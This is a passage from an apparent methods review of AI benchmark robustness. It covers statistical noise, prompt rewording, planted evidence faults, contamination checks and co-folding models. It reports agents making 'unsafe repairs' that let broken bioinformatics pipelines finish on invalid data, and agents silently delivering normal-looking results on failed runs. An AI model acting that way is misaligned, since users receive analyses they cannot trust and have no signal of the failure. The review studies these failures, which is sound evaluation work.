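### How to separate a change from ordinary variation

If a change has no effect, the solve rate on the altered version, q, equals the solve rate on the original, p. When a tester runs each version once, the chance that the original succeeds and the altered version fails is then p(1 − p). With a solve rate of 0.5, a quarter of problems will appear to break and another quarter will appear to improve. With a solve rate of 0.9, each share is 9%. A count of broken problems therefore means little until the tester subtracts the problems that improved.

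More runs reduce this noise. If a tester runs each version of one problem n times, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n )

If a model's true solve rate is 0.5 on both the original and the altered version of a problem, five runs of each give a standard error of 32 percentage points for the difference between the measured rates. Even four successes out of five on the original and one out of five on the altered version would be weak evidence that the change affected the model's success on that problem. With twenty runs of each, the standard error would still be 16 points.

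The average effect over many problems is much easier to measure. The tester runs both versions of every problem several times, subtracts one version's success rate from the other's for each problem, and averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

Subtracting within each problem helps because a hard problem is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out. How much this helps depends on how the problem was changed. In a test on images, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital distortions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition, where correctness varied little across the altered images.

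A tester can use the U-shaped curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's results to estimate roughly how small a drop this design could detect in bioinformatics. Most solve rates (p) on that curve are near 0 or 1, so the average of p(1 − p) is only about 0.046. With 90 problems, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of nine percentage points with one run of each version, or four points with five runs of each.

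These figures agree with *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which calculated that a paired comparison of two prompts on 99 coding problems couldn't reliably detect effects below about five points. The paper also warns against pooling all the runs as if each were a separate problem, since five runs of one problem provide less information about a model than one run on each of five problems.

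Large studies of rewording don't always run each version of a question more than once. According to *perturber*'s summary of earlier work, the way a question is phrased can account for up to half of the variation in a model's performance, and a single change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. Those figures appear to come from *Brittlebench* (2026), which used one run for each question and each change. It assumed that run-to-run variation was negligible and acknowledges that any such variation is mixed in with the other variation it measured. This could exaggerate the effect of rewording, because run-to-run variation can be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons between models, differences between runs on the same question typically add more noise than the choice of questions.

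In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested three models, at their least random setting, on 150 tasks that require calling a software function with the right inputs. They ran the original wording ten times and four altered wordings five times each. The alterations were tiny, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools.

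Different wordings barely changed average accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, stayed between 80% and 82%, but the wording affected which tasks it got right. The reported spreads imply that two runs of Gemini with the same wording disagreed on about 1% of tasks, while two runs with different wordings disagreed on 3% to 4%. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, disagreement rose from about 0.1% to nearly 3%. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it was about 1% whether or not the wording changed.

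Rewording has a much smaller effect than the main result of Chen and colleagues suggests. They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but they measured variation from rewording on individual tasks and variation from rerunning on the average of all 150. Averaging over 150 tasks makes random variation about 12 times smaller, which accounts for most of the gap.

### Data analysis with many runs

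*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of repeated runs. It tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers made five kinds of change and ran each 20 times per dataset. Two kinds were harmless: adding irrelevant columns and replacing the column names with generic labels. The other three were potentially misleading, such as shuffling the column names or telling the agent which answer to expect.

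At least one run produced a yes for each of the 11 datasets, but only five datasets passed both of the researchers' tests: the average answer had to be clearly above 50, and the agent had to answer differently when the researchers scrambled the data. Most verdicts settled within five runs, but the three least clear-cut datasets needed far more.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared altered runs with unaltered ones at each step of the analysis. They concluded that the changes made the agent's work more variable without pushing it in any particular direction. The agent's choice of main variables was the most stable step, and its final conclusion the least. A harmless change can therefore act like extra randomness and could make a reliable win brittle, even if no single detail of the problem explains the failures.

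Some of the variation comes from the questions themselves. When 29 teams of human analysts studied the soccer data, 76% concluded yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human conclusions were also more spread out.

In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt affected bioinformatics agents' results more than changing the dataset or rerunning the task did. But their longer prompts also contained useful advice about the analysis, so this wasn't a test of wording alone. The advice improved the agents' plans and code without significantly raising their success rates. With the longer prompts, agents sometimes made mistakes in steps they had carried out correctly with the short ones. The models date from early 2025, so the size of these effects may well be different now.

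### Ten models on professional tasks

A larger study supports the finding that irrelevant text can hurt agents. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark covering work across several software applications.

The team altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from an earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. They altered each in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information, or inserting an error, which made 12 altered versions of every task. A language model wrote the changes, and a second one checked that the expected answer was the same and that the agent could still reach it. When information was missing, for example, the agent might have to ask a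 simulated user for it. Only the irrelevant additions are harmless in the way that renaming a file is.

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. If the changes had no effect, the chance of all 20 scores falling would be about one in a million. In a breakdown for five of the models on APEX-Agents, irrelevant information lowered scores more than missing information or errors did. That breakdown covers 500 runs with irrelevant additions, compared with ten padded runs in *BioAgent Bench*. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request lowered scores the most.

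Models with the same clean score can respond very differently. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks. On the altered tasks Hunyuan fell to 54.1 and Qwen to 36.4, so Qwen lost almost three times as much. (Some of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan.)

The gap between the altered scores is well supported, because each score averages 300 runs and should have a run-to-run error of at most about three points. The clean scores are much less certain, because each comes from one run of each of 25 tasks. They could easily be off by several points, and the tie at 64.0 may be partly luck. If Qwen's true clean score were 55, its loss would be 34% instead of 43%, still about twice Hunyuan's. Running every clean task five times would have more than halved the run-to-run error in the clean scores and increased the total number of runs by less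 than a third.

The Toolathlon comparisons are even weaker. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative loss, 55.6%, but it had solved only four of the 25 clean tasks.

Even when an agent still succeeds after the change, it may use more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Hunyuan's successful runs used 73% more tokens on the altered tasks. The median hardly changed, so most of the increase came from a few very long runs. Under a strict time limit, some of those runs might have counted as failures.

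### Easy questions

Models can be brittle on simple problems too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. They keep the logic of the original but not always its answer, so this test is slightly broader than one that uses only changes that preserve the answer. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

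The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

A drop is inevitable when a test requires 16 correct answers in a row. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would pass only 61% of families. The real models did better because their failures were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

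Rerunning the same questions would miss some of the failures of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, and its chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row was 97.5%. Its score for whole families was lower, at 92.4%, because it could answer most versions in a family correctly and still fail on one.

When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. Different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on a particular variant, which was answered incorrectly in 78 of 108 runs. The other three questions together had 11 wrong answers.

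These failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The results also don't show that people are more consistent, because the human volunteers tried only the original questions. They answered 90.8% of those correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image, such as miscounting objects. Such errors matter less for an agent that works mainly with text and tables. But on the families without images, the nine best models scored only 83% to 97%.

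## False or damaged evidence that the model should notice

Sometimes a model fails by giving any answer at all. Suppose the files for samples 7, 9, 10 and 12 in the twelve-sample problem are empty. Those are the only samples in which the experimenters turned down the second gene, so the remaining data can't identify that gene. A model that names one anyway has failed, even if it guesses correctly.

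The empty files are an evidence fault, meaning false, conflicting or damaged information that a competent solver should notice. The right response depends on what the fault leaves intact:

- **Correct the fault.** If the label on sample 3 says "control" but its gene activity matches samples 1, 4 and 11, the solver can fix the label and report the change.
- **Keep to the true answer.** If a note in the folder names a third gene and the raw data contradict it, the solver should trust the data.
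- **Stop and report.** If the necessary data are gone, the solver should say so.

An agent fails silently when it keeps using invalid evidence and delivers a normal-looking result. A model could have this weakness even if it solves the intact problem five times out of five.

### Faults planted partway through a problem

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested how agents respond when something goes wrong during a long scientific task. They built their benchmark, SciARP, in three steps:

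1. They took 620 problems with known solutions from four existing benchmarks in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. One of the four, BixBench, consists of bioinformatics analyses.
2. A language model split each problem into 3 to 13 turns, with later turns relying on earlier results.
3. A language model then planted a fault at a point where later work would use the affected information. There were 13 types of fault in four groups, and both a model and human reviewers checked the results.

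Eight models worked through the clean and altered versions separately, three times each. Every run was live, so an agent could notice a fault late and go back.

A run counted as accurate only if its final answer matched the original one and its method was valid. The graders also scored each turn from the fault onwards on whether its information was correct, whether its reasoning was valid, and whether it made progress by producing what the next step needed. The table shows the average losses in percentage points.

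| What the fault affected | Accuracy | Correct information | Valid reasoning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem | 9.4 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Conclusion | 31.5 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 17.5 |

Evidence faults lowered accuracy by 21.7 points but progress by only 1.2. Lyu and colleagues read this as silent failure, and they are probably right, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because accuracy is all or nothing. If a fault spoils only the last of six turns, the agent gets no credit for accuracy but loses at most a sixth of the progress score. Valid reasoning is fairer to compare with progress because both scores average over turns. When the fault was altered data, valid reasoning fell by 13.5 points and progress by 2.1. An agent that stopped to report a fault would also have lost progress,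 so the agents must almost never have stopped.

Of the failures caused by altered data, 58% first appeared at least two turns after the fault, when the agent used the bad number. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% lasted to the end of the task. That figure excludes faults that an agent rejected immediately and effects limited to one turn, so it isn't the share of all faults that misled agents.

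### Whether the original answer was still recoverable

In one genetics analysis with altered data, the agent must compare how common missense variants are among 19 variants from patients and six from control parents. (A missense variant changes a building block of a protein, while a synonymous one leaves the protein the same.) Each group has two missense variants, so the difference in proportions is 2/6 − 2/19 = 0.2281.

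In the altered version, the table lists one of the parents' missense variants as synonymous. The agent accepts the label and counts one missense variant out of six. It then does every remaining step correctly and reports 1/6 − 2/19 = 0.0614, about a quarter of the true difference.

Whether the agent should have caught this depends on whether it could see another field in the original record, which gives the variant's type as missense. If it could, a careful solver could have noticed the contradiction and corrected the label. Otherwise, 0.0614 was the correct result for the data provided, even though SciARP marked it wrong.

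The same problem affects other fault types, because success always meant matching the original answer. None of the quality checks that Lyu and colleagues list tests whether a solver could still reach that answer. The table compares their published examples with the average loss for each type.

| Fault | Published example | Could a solver recover the original answer? | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
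| Conflicting sources | An unsupported summary contradicts the patient records | Yes, the records are still there | 5.7 |
| False citation | A cited study reports a larger effect than the data contain | Yes, the data are still there | 11.2 |
| Missing condition | The radioactivity of living wood is missing from a carbon-dating problem | No, except by guessing the value | 21.5 |
| False premise | The agent is told to read negative values as higher gene activity in disease | Yes, by rejecting the premise | 25.6 |
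| Altered data | One variant has the wrong label | Only if the other field is visible | 44.5 |

Agents did fairly well when the correct evidence was still available and they only had to choose it over a bad source. The largest loss came from altered data, where the correct answer may sometimes have been impossible to reach. Without altered data, the average loss for evidence faults drops from 21.7 to 14.2 points. These are single examples, though, and other altered datasets may have contained enough clues to reach the correct answer.

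The carbon-dating example shows how the scoring can penalise good behaviour. In the clean problem, living wood has 15.3 decay events per minute, which makes the sample about 15,400 years old. When that number was missing, the agent supplied 15.0 from memory and got 15,200 years. It should have pointed out the gap or asked for the value. But an agent that stopped to do either would also have failed, because it would not have given the answer 15,400.

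The large loss for reasoning faults needs similar caution. In one example, the agent correctly calculates an error term for the volume of a cone. A later turn gives double that value and tells the agent to "use the recorded component". The agent obeys and gets the wrong total. Ideally it would have reported the discrepancy, but its mistake came partly from following an instruction, which is different from overlooking a damaged file.

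Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the smallest loss under evidence faults, at 15.4 points, but it was also the automatic grader, and its grading could have been biased toward its own runs. The grader wasn't told which model had produced a run, and a run passed only if human assessors agreed. The assessors could therefore correct Opus 5 if it wrongly passed its own runs, but not if it wrongly failed other models' runs. Such bias should also have raised its accuracy on clean runs. On the problems used for evidence faults, its clean accuracy was about 90%, the lowest of the eight, so any bias was probably small.

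### Pipelines that nobody can repair

FlowBench, a 2026 benchmark for bioinformatics agents, includes some faults that should make an agent stop. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Kurjan and Cribbs gave broken pipelines to 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, running each test three times. One pipeline had a sequencing file that was cut off partway, and another had an empty input file. An agent should stop in these cases because it can't recreate the missing data, though it could fix a fault such as a wrong command.

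The worst response was an "unsafe repair", a change that lets the program finish normally even though the data are still invalid. For example, an agent might make a pipeline skip an empty file. The user then sees a completed analysis and has no reason to look for a problem.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the unfixable faults. It correctly refused 75% of the time and never made an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs 50% of the time, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42% of the time.

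These percentages probably come from few runs. They are all consistent with 12 runs per model, such as three runs on each of four faults, but also with 24 or 36. With 12 runs and a uniform prior, Opus 4.7's true rate of unsafe repairs could be anywhere up to about 25%, and o3's could be between 25% and 75%. Three runs on the same broken file also provide less information than one run on each of three different files. The results are good evidence that some models often made unsafe repairs, but they aren't enough to rank models with similar scores.

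Several of the models are also old. o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several newer Opus models since 4.7. The preprint *FlowBench* concludes that agent architecture and better-judged refusals now matter more than model size. Its authors work at Entelo Bio, which publishes the agent software used in the test, so this conclusion suits their company. Their code is public, so others can repeat the test on current models.

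In contrast, when the same 23 models had to interpret finished results, all of them correctly declined questions that the evidence couldn't answer. Kurjan and Cribbs conclude that declining a question and halting a pipeline are separate skills. The framing may also matter, because a request to get a broken pipeline working implies that someone can fix it. *BioAgent Bench* also found weak checking of input files.

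### Why false information is harder to catch than missing information

A calculation can continue with a false number but not with a missing one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested whether this affects what models notice. He took school mathematics problems that lacked a fact needed for the final question and added an unsupported statement that was either useless or usable in the calculation. In one problem, which asked how many dollars a man called Jones made, the useless statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, and the usable one was that he sold each item for $3.

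When given the useless statement, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When given the usable one, it multiplied 14 items by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price wasn't in the original problem. The usable statement made four small models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to reply that they couldn't answer.

This isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who says "given that each costs $3" usually wants the listener to use that price, and nobody had told the models to reject new information. Madiraju avoided this objection in a second experiment, where he took a worked solution and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one that the model could check against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time with the number missing but 34.5% with the wrong number.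 It flagged the wrong numbers in about a third of cases. He ran this experiment on just one very small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

SciARP's results support the same conclusion, since altered data reduced accuracy twice as much as a missing condition did. But the two faults appeared in different sets of problems, and the original answer wasn't always recoverable.

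*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that get their information from software tools. It tested five agents on 120 scenarios each. In 40 of these, a tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without any error message. The best agent, a DeepSeek model, handled 29 of those 40 and 76 of the other 80. The weakest, a Llama model, handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population but received a figure from the 2011 census. Three of them reported it as current, although the year was in the data. The other two noticed the date and gave the latest figure.

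Silent failure also happens when nobody has planted a fault. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of a data-analysis agent. In 405 of them, the agent delivered normal-looking results without reporting any failure.

Asking a model to check the question first may not help. When Madiraju told the same small model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. A better prompt or a larger model might do much better.

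### Whether more capable models notice more faults

SciARP gives little evidence that the models that score highest on clean problems are also the best at noticing faults. When Lyu and colleagues planted a false premise, GPT-5.6's score fell from 96% to 65%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 95% to 74%.

That comparison covers only two models and one type of fault, but the wider pattern is similar. With evidence faults, the eight models' accuracy ranged from about 67% to 76%, and its correlation with their clean accuracy was only about 0.2, calculated from the published tables. This is a better test than comparing clean accuracy with the number of points lost, because a model that starts higher can lose more points. But all eight models scored at least 89% on the clean problems, so the result is little evidence about weaker models.

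Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested the decision to stop more directly. They removed the tools that several strong models had all used to complete a task. Human reviewers checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. A missing tool is different from damaged data, but here too the agent should stop and say what is missing.

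GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks. The worst, a small Qwen model, continued on 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed a larger share of the ordinary tasks than any other model, 59.6%, but continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones.

Larger models didn't always do better. The largest Qwen model wrongly continued much less often than the smallest (44.7% against 73.9%), but the rate didn't fall steadily with size. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one because it was more likely to keep trying other approaches. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced wrong continuations by 14.6 points in two mid-sized Qwen models, but increased them by 4.7 points in the largest.

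Earlier studies of unanswerable questions disagree in the same way. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were barely better at declining to answer, and that training models to reason made them worse at it even as their answers became more accurate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to be better at declining. The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. In *AbstentionBench*, models that answered more accurately were better at noticing when a mathematics problem lacked information needed to solve it, but worse at declining questions about events after their training data ended.

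A model seems to need both subject knowledge and a willingness to stop. Subject knowledge lets it recognise that a result is impossible or that two files conflict, and general improvements in models should help with that. Its willingness to stop when it could still produce something probably depends more on how its developer trained it. The contrast between the Qwen and Llama families fits this explanation. So do the FlowBench results, in which Opus 4.7 was among the most capable models and also the safest, while some of the reasoning models were among the least safe.

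A test of a model's willingness to stop needs intact problems as well as broken ones, because a model that refused every task would score perfectly on those with unfixable faults. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the two models that were best at stopping, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the smallest shares of ordinary tasks, 51.1% and 50.1%. Some of their apparent good judgement may therefore have been a general tendency to give up.

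## Right answers reached by recall or a shortcut

A model that recognises a published study from its training can solve a problem on all five attempts and still fail on the next dataset. In the twelve-sample problem, it could name the two genes every time even if it analyses RNA data badly. Renaming the files wouldn't reveal the recall, because the remembered genes would still be correct.

Three terms describe how this can happen:

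- **Recall** means giving an answer stored during training instead of working it out from the problem.
- **Contamination** means that the training data contain test material, such as the question, the answer key or the study behind them. It makes recall possible but doesn't prove that recall happened.
- **A shortcut** is a feature that gives the right answer on the test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A file name that contains the gene's name would be one. So would a habit of guessing the gene that researchers knock down most often.

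Experts rely on memory too. A biologist who sees a very active albumin gene will suspect liver cells without looking anything up. But that knowledge helps with every new sample of liver cells, unlike the remembered result of one study, which helps only with that study's data.

### Expertise or shortcut in BioMysteryBench

Claude's use of recognised sequences and remembered findings in BioMysteryBench is hard to classify.

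There are good reasons to count answering by recall or a shortcut as expertise. Anthropic compares it to the discovery of the first eukaryotic promoter, a stretch of DNA that helps to switch on a gene. A scientist found it by noticing that the letters "TATA" kept appearing just before genes. The model is also allowed to look facts up in public databases, so it would be odd to object when it recalls the same facts from memory.

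One reason to suspect a shortcut is that the data come from real experiments. If a dataset is public, the paper describing it may be in the training data, and that paper probably names the gene that the experimenters knocked out. Mythos Preview explained the reliable wins by writing that on solvable problems "the model is retrieving something it reliably knows", which could mean general biology or the answer itself. Anthropic also mentions one human-solvable problem where prior knowledge led Claude to the wrong answer. Claude can therefore trust its memory too much, but so can human experts, and one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

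Recognising a viral sequence looks more like expertise than the shortcut of recognising a dataset, because the sequence identifies the virus in any patient's sample. A transcript may not show which of the two the model recognised, but testing it on a version of the problem with a different correct answer can.

For the twelve-sample problem, a tester could keep the question, the cell type and the number of samples, but swap in unpublished data from an experiment on two other genes. A model that names the new genes is following the data, while one that names the old genes is recalling them. If it names any other pair, the result is unclear, because the new signal may be harder to find. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same logic to mathematics problems, where a small edit that changes the meaning should change a reasoned answer but may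 not change a memorised one.

Many studies report only how far accuracy falls. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of the original problems and solves each of the rest with probability s. Its accuracy on the originals is then

A = r + (1 − r)s

If recall is useless on the altered problems and they are exactly as hard, its accuracy on them is B = s. Therefore

r = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A fall in accuracy from 90% on the original problems to 80% on altered ones would mean that the model had recalled half of the original answers, although it could have worked most of them out anyway. But if the altered problems are harder, accuracy could fall that much even if the model had recalled none of them. The main thing to check in these studies is therefore whether the altered problems are as hard as the originals.

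### Altered problems in mathematics

An early example is *MATH-Perturb*, in which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems, and wrote two variants of each. The original method could solve the simple variant but not the hard one, and both variants had new answers.

The best models of the time scored well on the simple variants. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. The annotators designed those problems to be harder, so the drop alone isn't evidence of recall.

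MATH has some problems for training models and others for testing them, and comparing the two sets gives a better sign of recall. Averaged over the 18 models, the simple changes lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the training problems but by only 0.1 points on the test problems. Both sets got the same kind of change, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The extreme case was MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, which fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. By the formula above, it had recalled about 27% of the training problems. Without this model, the average losses are 3.0 points on the training problems and 0.3 on the test problems.

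Huang and colleagues also examined the models' wrong answers. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order and each speaker must sit next to the one before, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. On 20 further attempts it was right half the time, and about three of its ten errors were of this kind. So a model that can use the right method can still use a familiar but wrong one on some attempts. From 20 errors per model, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorised material caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes on the hard variants and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

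A larger successor, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025), uses 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a famously difficult contest for North American undergraduates. It adds five variants of each problem. Four only rename the variables, which preserves the answer. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but should keep the overall plan of the proof. In one case, a buoy made with two cones gets one cone instead. The same five steps solve both versions, but the buoy's best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to 1.55.

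All 18 models did worse on the rewritten problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest, fell from 78.4% to 63.5%, while renaming never lowered its score below 72.8%. Average accuracy across the models fell from about 28% to 18%. Hao and colleagues conclude that current models' main weakness is applying a plan in a new setting.

The paper's own check on difficulty weakens this conclusion. A language model compared each original with its rewrite, without seeing any test results, and rated 537 of the pairs equally hard and 487 of the rewrites harder. On the equally hard pairs, average accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 18.1%, a relative loss of 16%, compared with about 35% over the whole set. Applying the formula for r roughly to these averages gives 4% instead of 12%. Even 4% is probably too high, because the most damaging kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the same problems without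 changing any mathematics. Much of the overall drop therefore seems to come from the rewrites being harder.

Chance also inflates one of their measures. They report that, of the problems it had originally solved, the median model failed 40% when the variables were renamed and 70% when the problem was rewritten. But each model attempted each version only once, and renaming lowered average accuracy by two or three percentage points, so most of the failures after renaming were probably ordinary variation between runs.

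Hao and colleagues later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of the problems. Its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9% on the 76 pairs with usable results, losing 24 problems and gaining six. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped by an average of 22.6 points over three runs, so chance can't explain the gap, though a difference in difficulty still might. Intel's DeepMath, an agent that could run Python code, fell from 27.5% to 20.0% on 40 problems. Its score fell further under three of the four kinds of renaming, but the sample was too small to show whether any of these losses were real.

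The objection about difficulty applies to any change of numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the mathematical constraints, and argues for changing only the text. But text changes usually leave the old answer correct, so they can't reveal whether a model is repeating it. A more informative test is to change the numbers and count how often models still give the old answer. *GeoLaux* (2025) did this with 159 geometry problems and found that performance barely changed and the models almost never gave an old answer. Some benchmarks therefore pass a test for contamination, so each benchmark needs its own.

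### Medical questions with the right option removed

The best-known test of this kind in medicine is by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They sampled 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions.

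| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Fewer correct answers, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

(The study's text gives different drops for three of the models, but those in its table match the scores.)

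Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on each. The drops are too large to dismiss, but the reasoning required does differ slightly. In the original, a model can choose "Reassurance" because it is the best of the listed options. In the altered version, it must rule out every remaining option, including one that a doctor might consider second best.

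Models may also avoid "none of the above" because of the format itself. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* found this pattern with bladder images, where remembered exam answers are an unlikely explanation. When none of the listed diagnoses was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o chose "none of the above" only 9.5% to 27.3% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did so 45.5% of the time, or 63.6% when given examples. The two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study also had the smallest losses, so some of this weakness may depend on how developers train a model.

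The design also can't detect a model repeating its old answer, because that answer is no longer on the list. If the new option kept the old one's letter, a model that remembered only the letter would still get the question right. It would be better to keep all the options and change the patient's case, for instance by adding a symptom that makes reassurance dangerous and surgery correct.

Bedi and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date. A newer study, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, takes the MedQA questions that each model answered correctly and changes them in ways meant to change the correct answer. Using only questions the model got right helps to separate weak reasoning from missing knowledge. But some of those right answers were lucky, so a model would probably miss some of the questions on a second try even if they were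 unchanged, and only rerunning the unchanged questions would show how many.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Structural biology offers a cleaner test, because physics determines what should happen after the change. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. They aren't language models, but we can likewise ask whether they work out where the molecule fits or repeat a familiar arrangement.

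In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill disrupted a protein's binding pocket and checked whether co-folding models still placed the molecule there. The protein was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They made three versions of CDK2, each with a different change to the 11 amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) that touch the ATP, and gave each version to four models. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

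| Change to the pocket | Predicted position of ATP | Simulated chance of staying bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct in all four models | 61% |
| Side chains removed | Nearly unchanged in all four | 42% |
| Filled with bulky side chains | Entirely inside the pocket in two models, still biased towards it in the others | 0% |
| Amino acids swapped for dissimilar ones | Still in the pocket | 0% |

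Removing the side chains is a weak test, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay bound anyway. The other two changes are much more convincing tests. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 other complexes with AlphaFold 3. After each change, more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed in the same position. Even among predictions with confidence scores above 80, of which 78% were correct before the changes, 42% to 52% still had the original position afterwards. AlphaFold 3 moved the molecule in many cases, but far less often than it should have.

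Simple recall of the training examples doesn't fully explain this. Three of the four models behaved the same way with MEK1, a protein complex that was in none of their training sets, and AlphaFold 3 was no more likely to keep predicting the old pocket for proteins with many training examples. Masters and colleagues suggest that the models use a shortcut instead. The models receive extra input from a database search for related proteins, and changing a few amino acids probably doesn't affect the search results. Much of the input would then still point to the old pocket.

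One objection is that a co-folding model has to place the molecule somewhere, and only a low confidence score can indicate that the molecule doesn't bind. Masters and colleagues reply that the model could place it elsewhere on the protein's surface, but no place is really correct for a molecule that doesn't bind at all.

It also matters whether a change alters the correct answer. In another experiment, the researchers added methyl groups (small clusters of atoms) to a glucose molecule to stop it from binding. Chai-1, one of the four models, moved the glucose out after the first addition, and the researchers describe this as the expected response. But in their simulation, the glucose still had an 81% chance of being bound after the first addition and a 6% chance after the second, so Chai-1 probably moved it too early.

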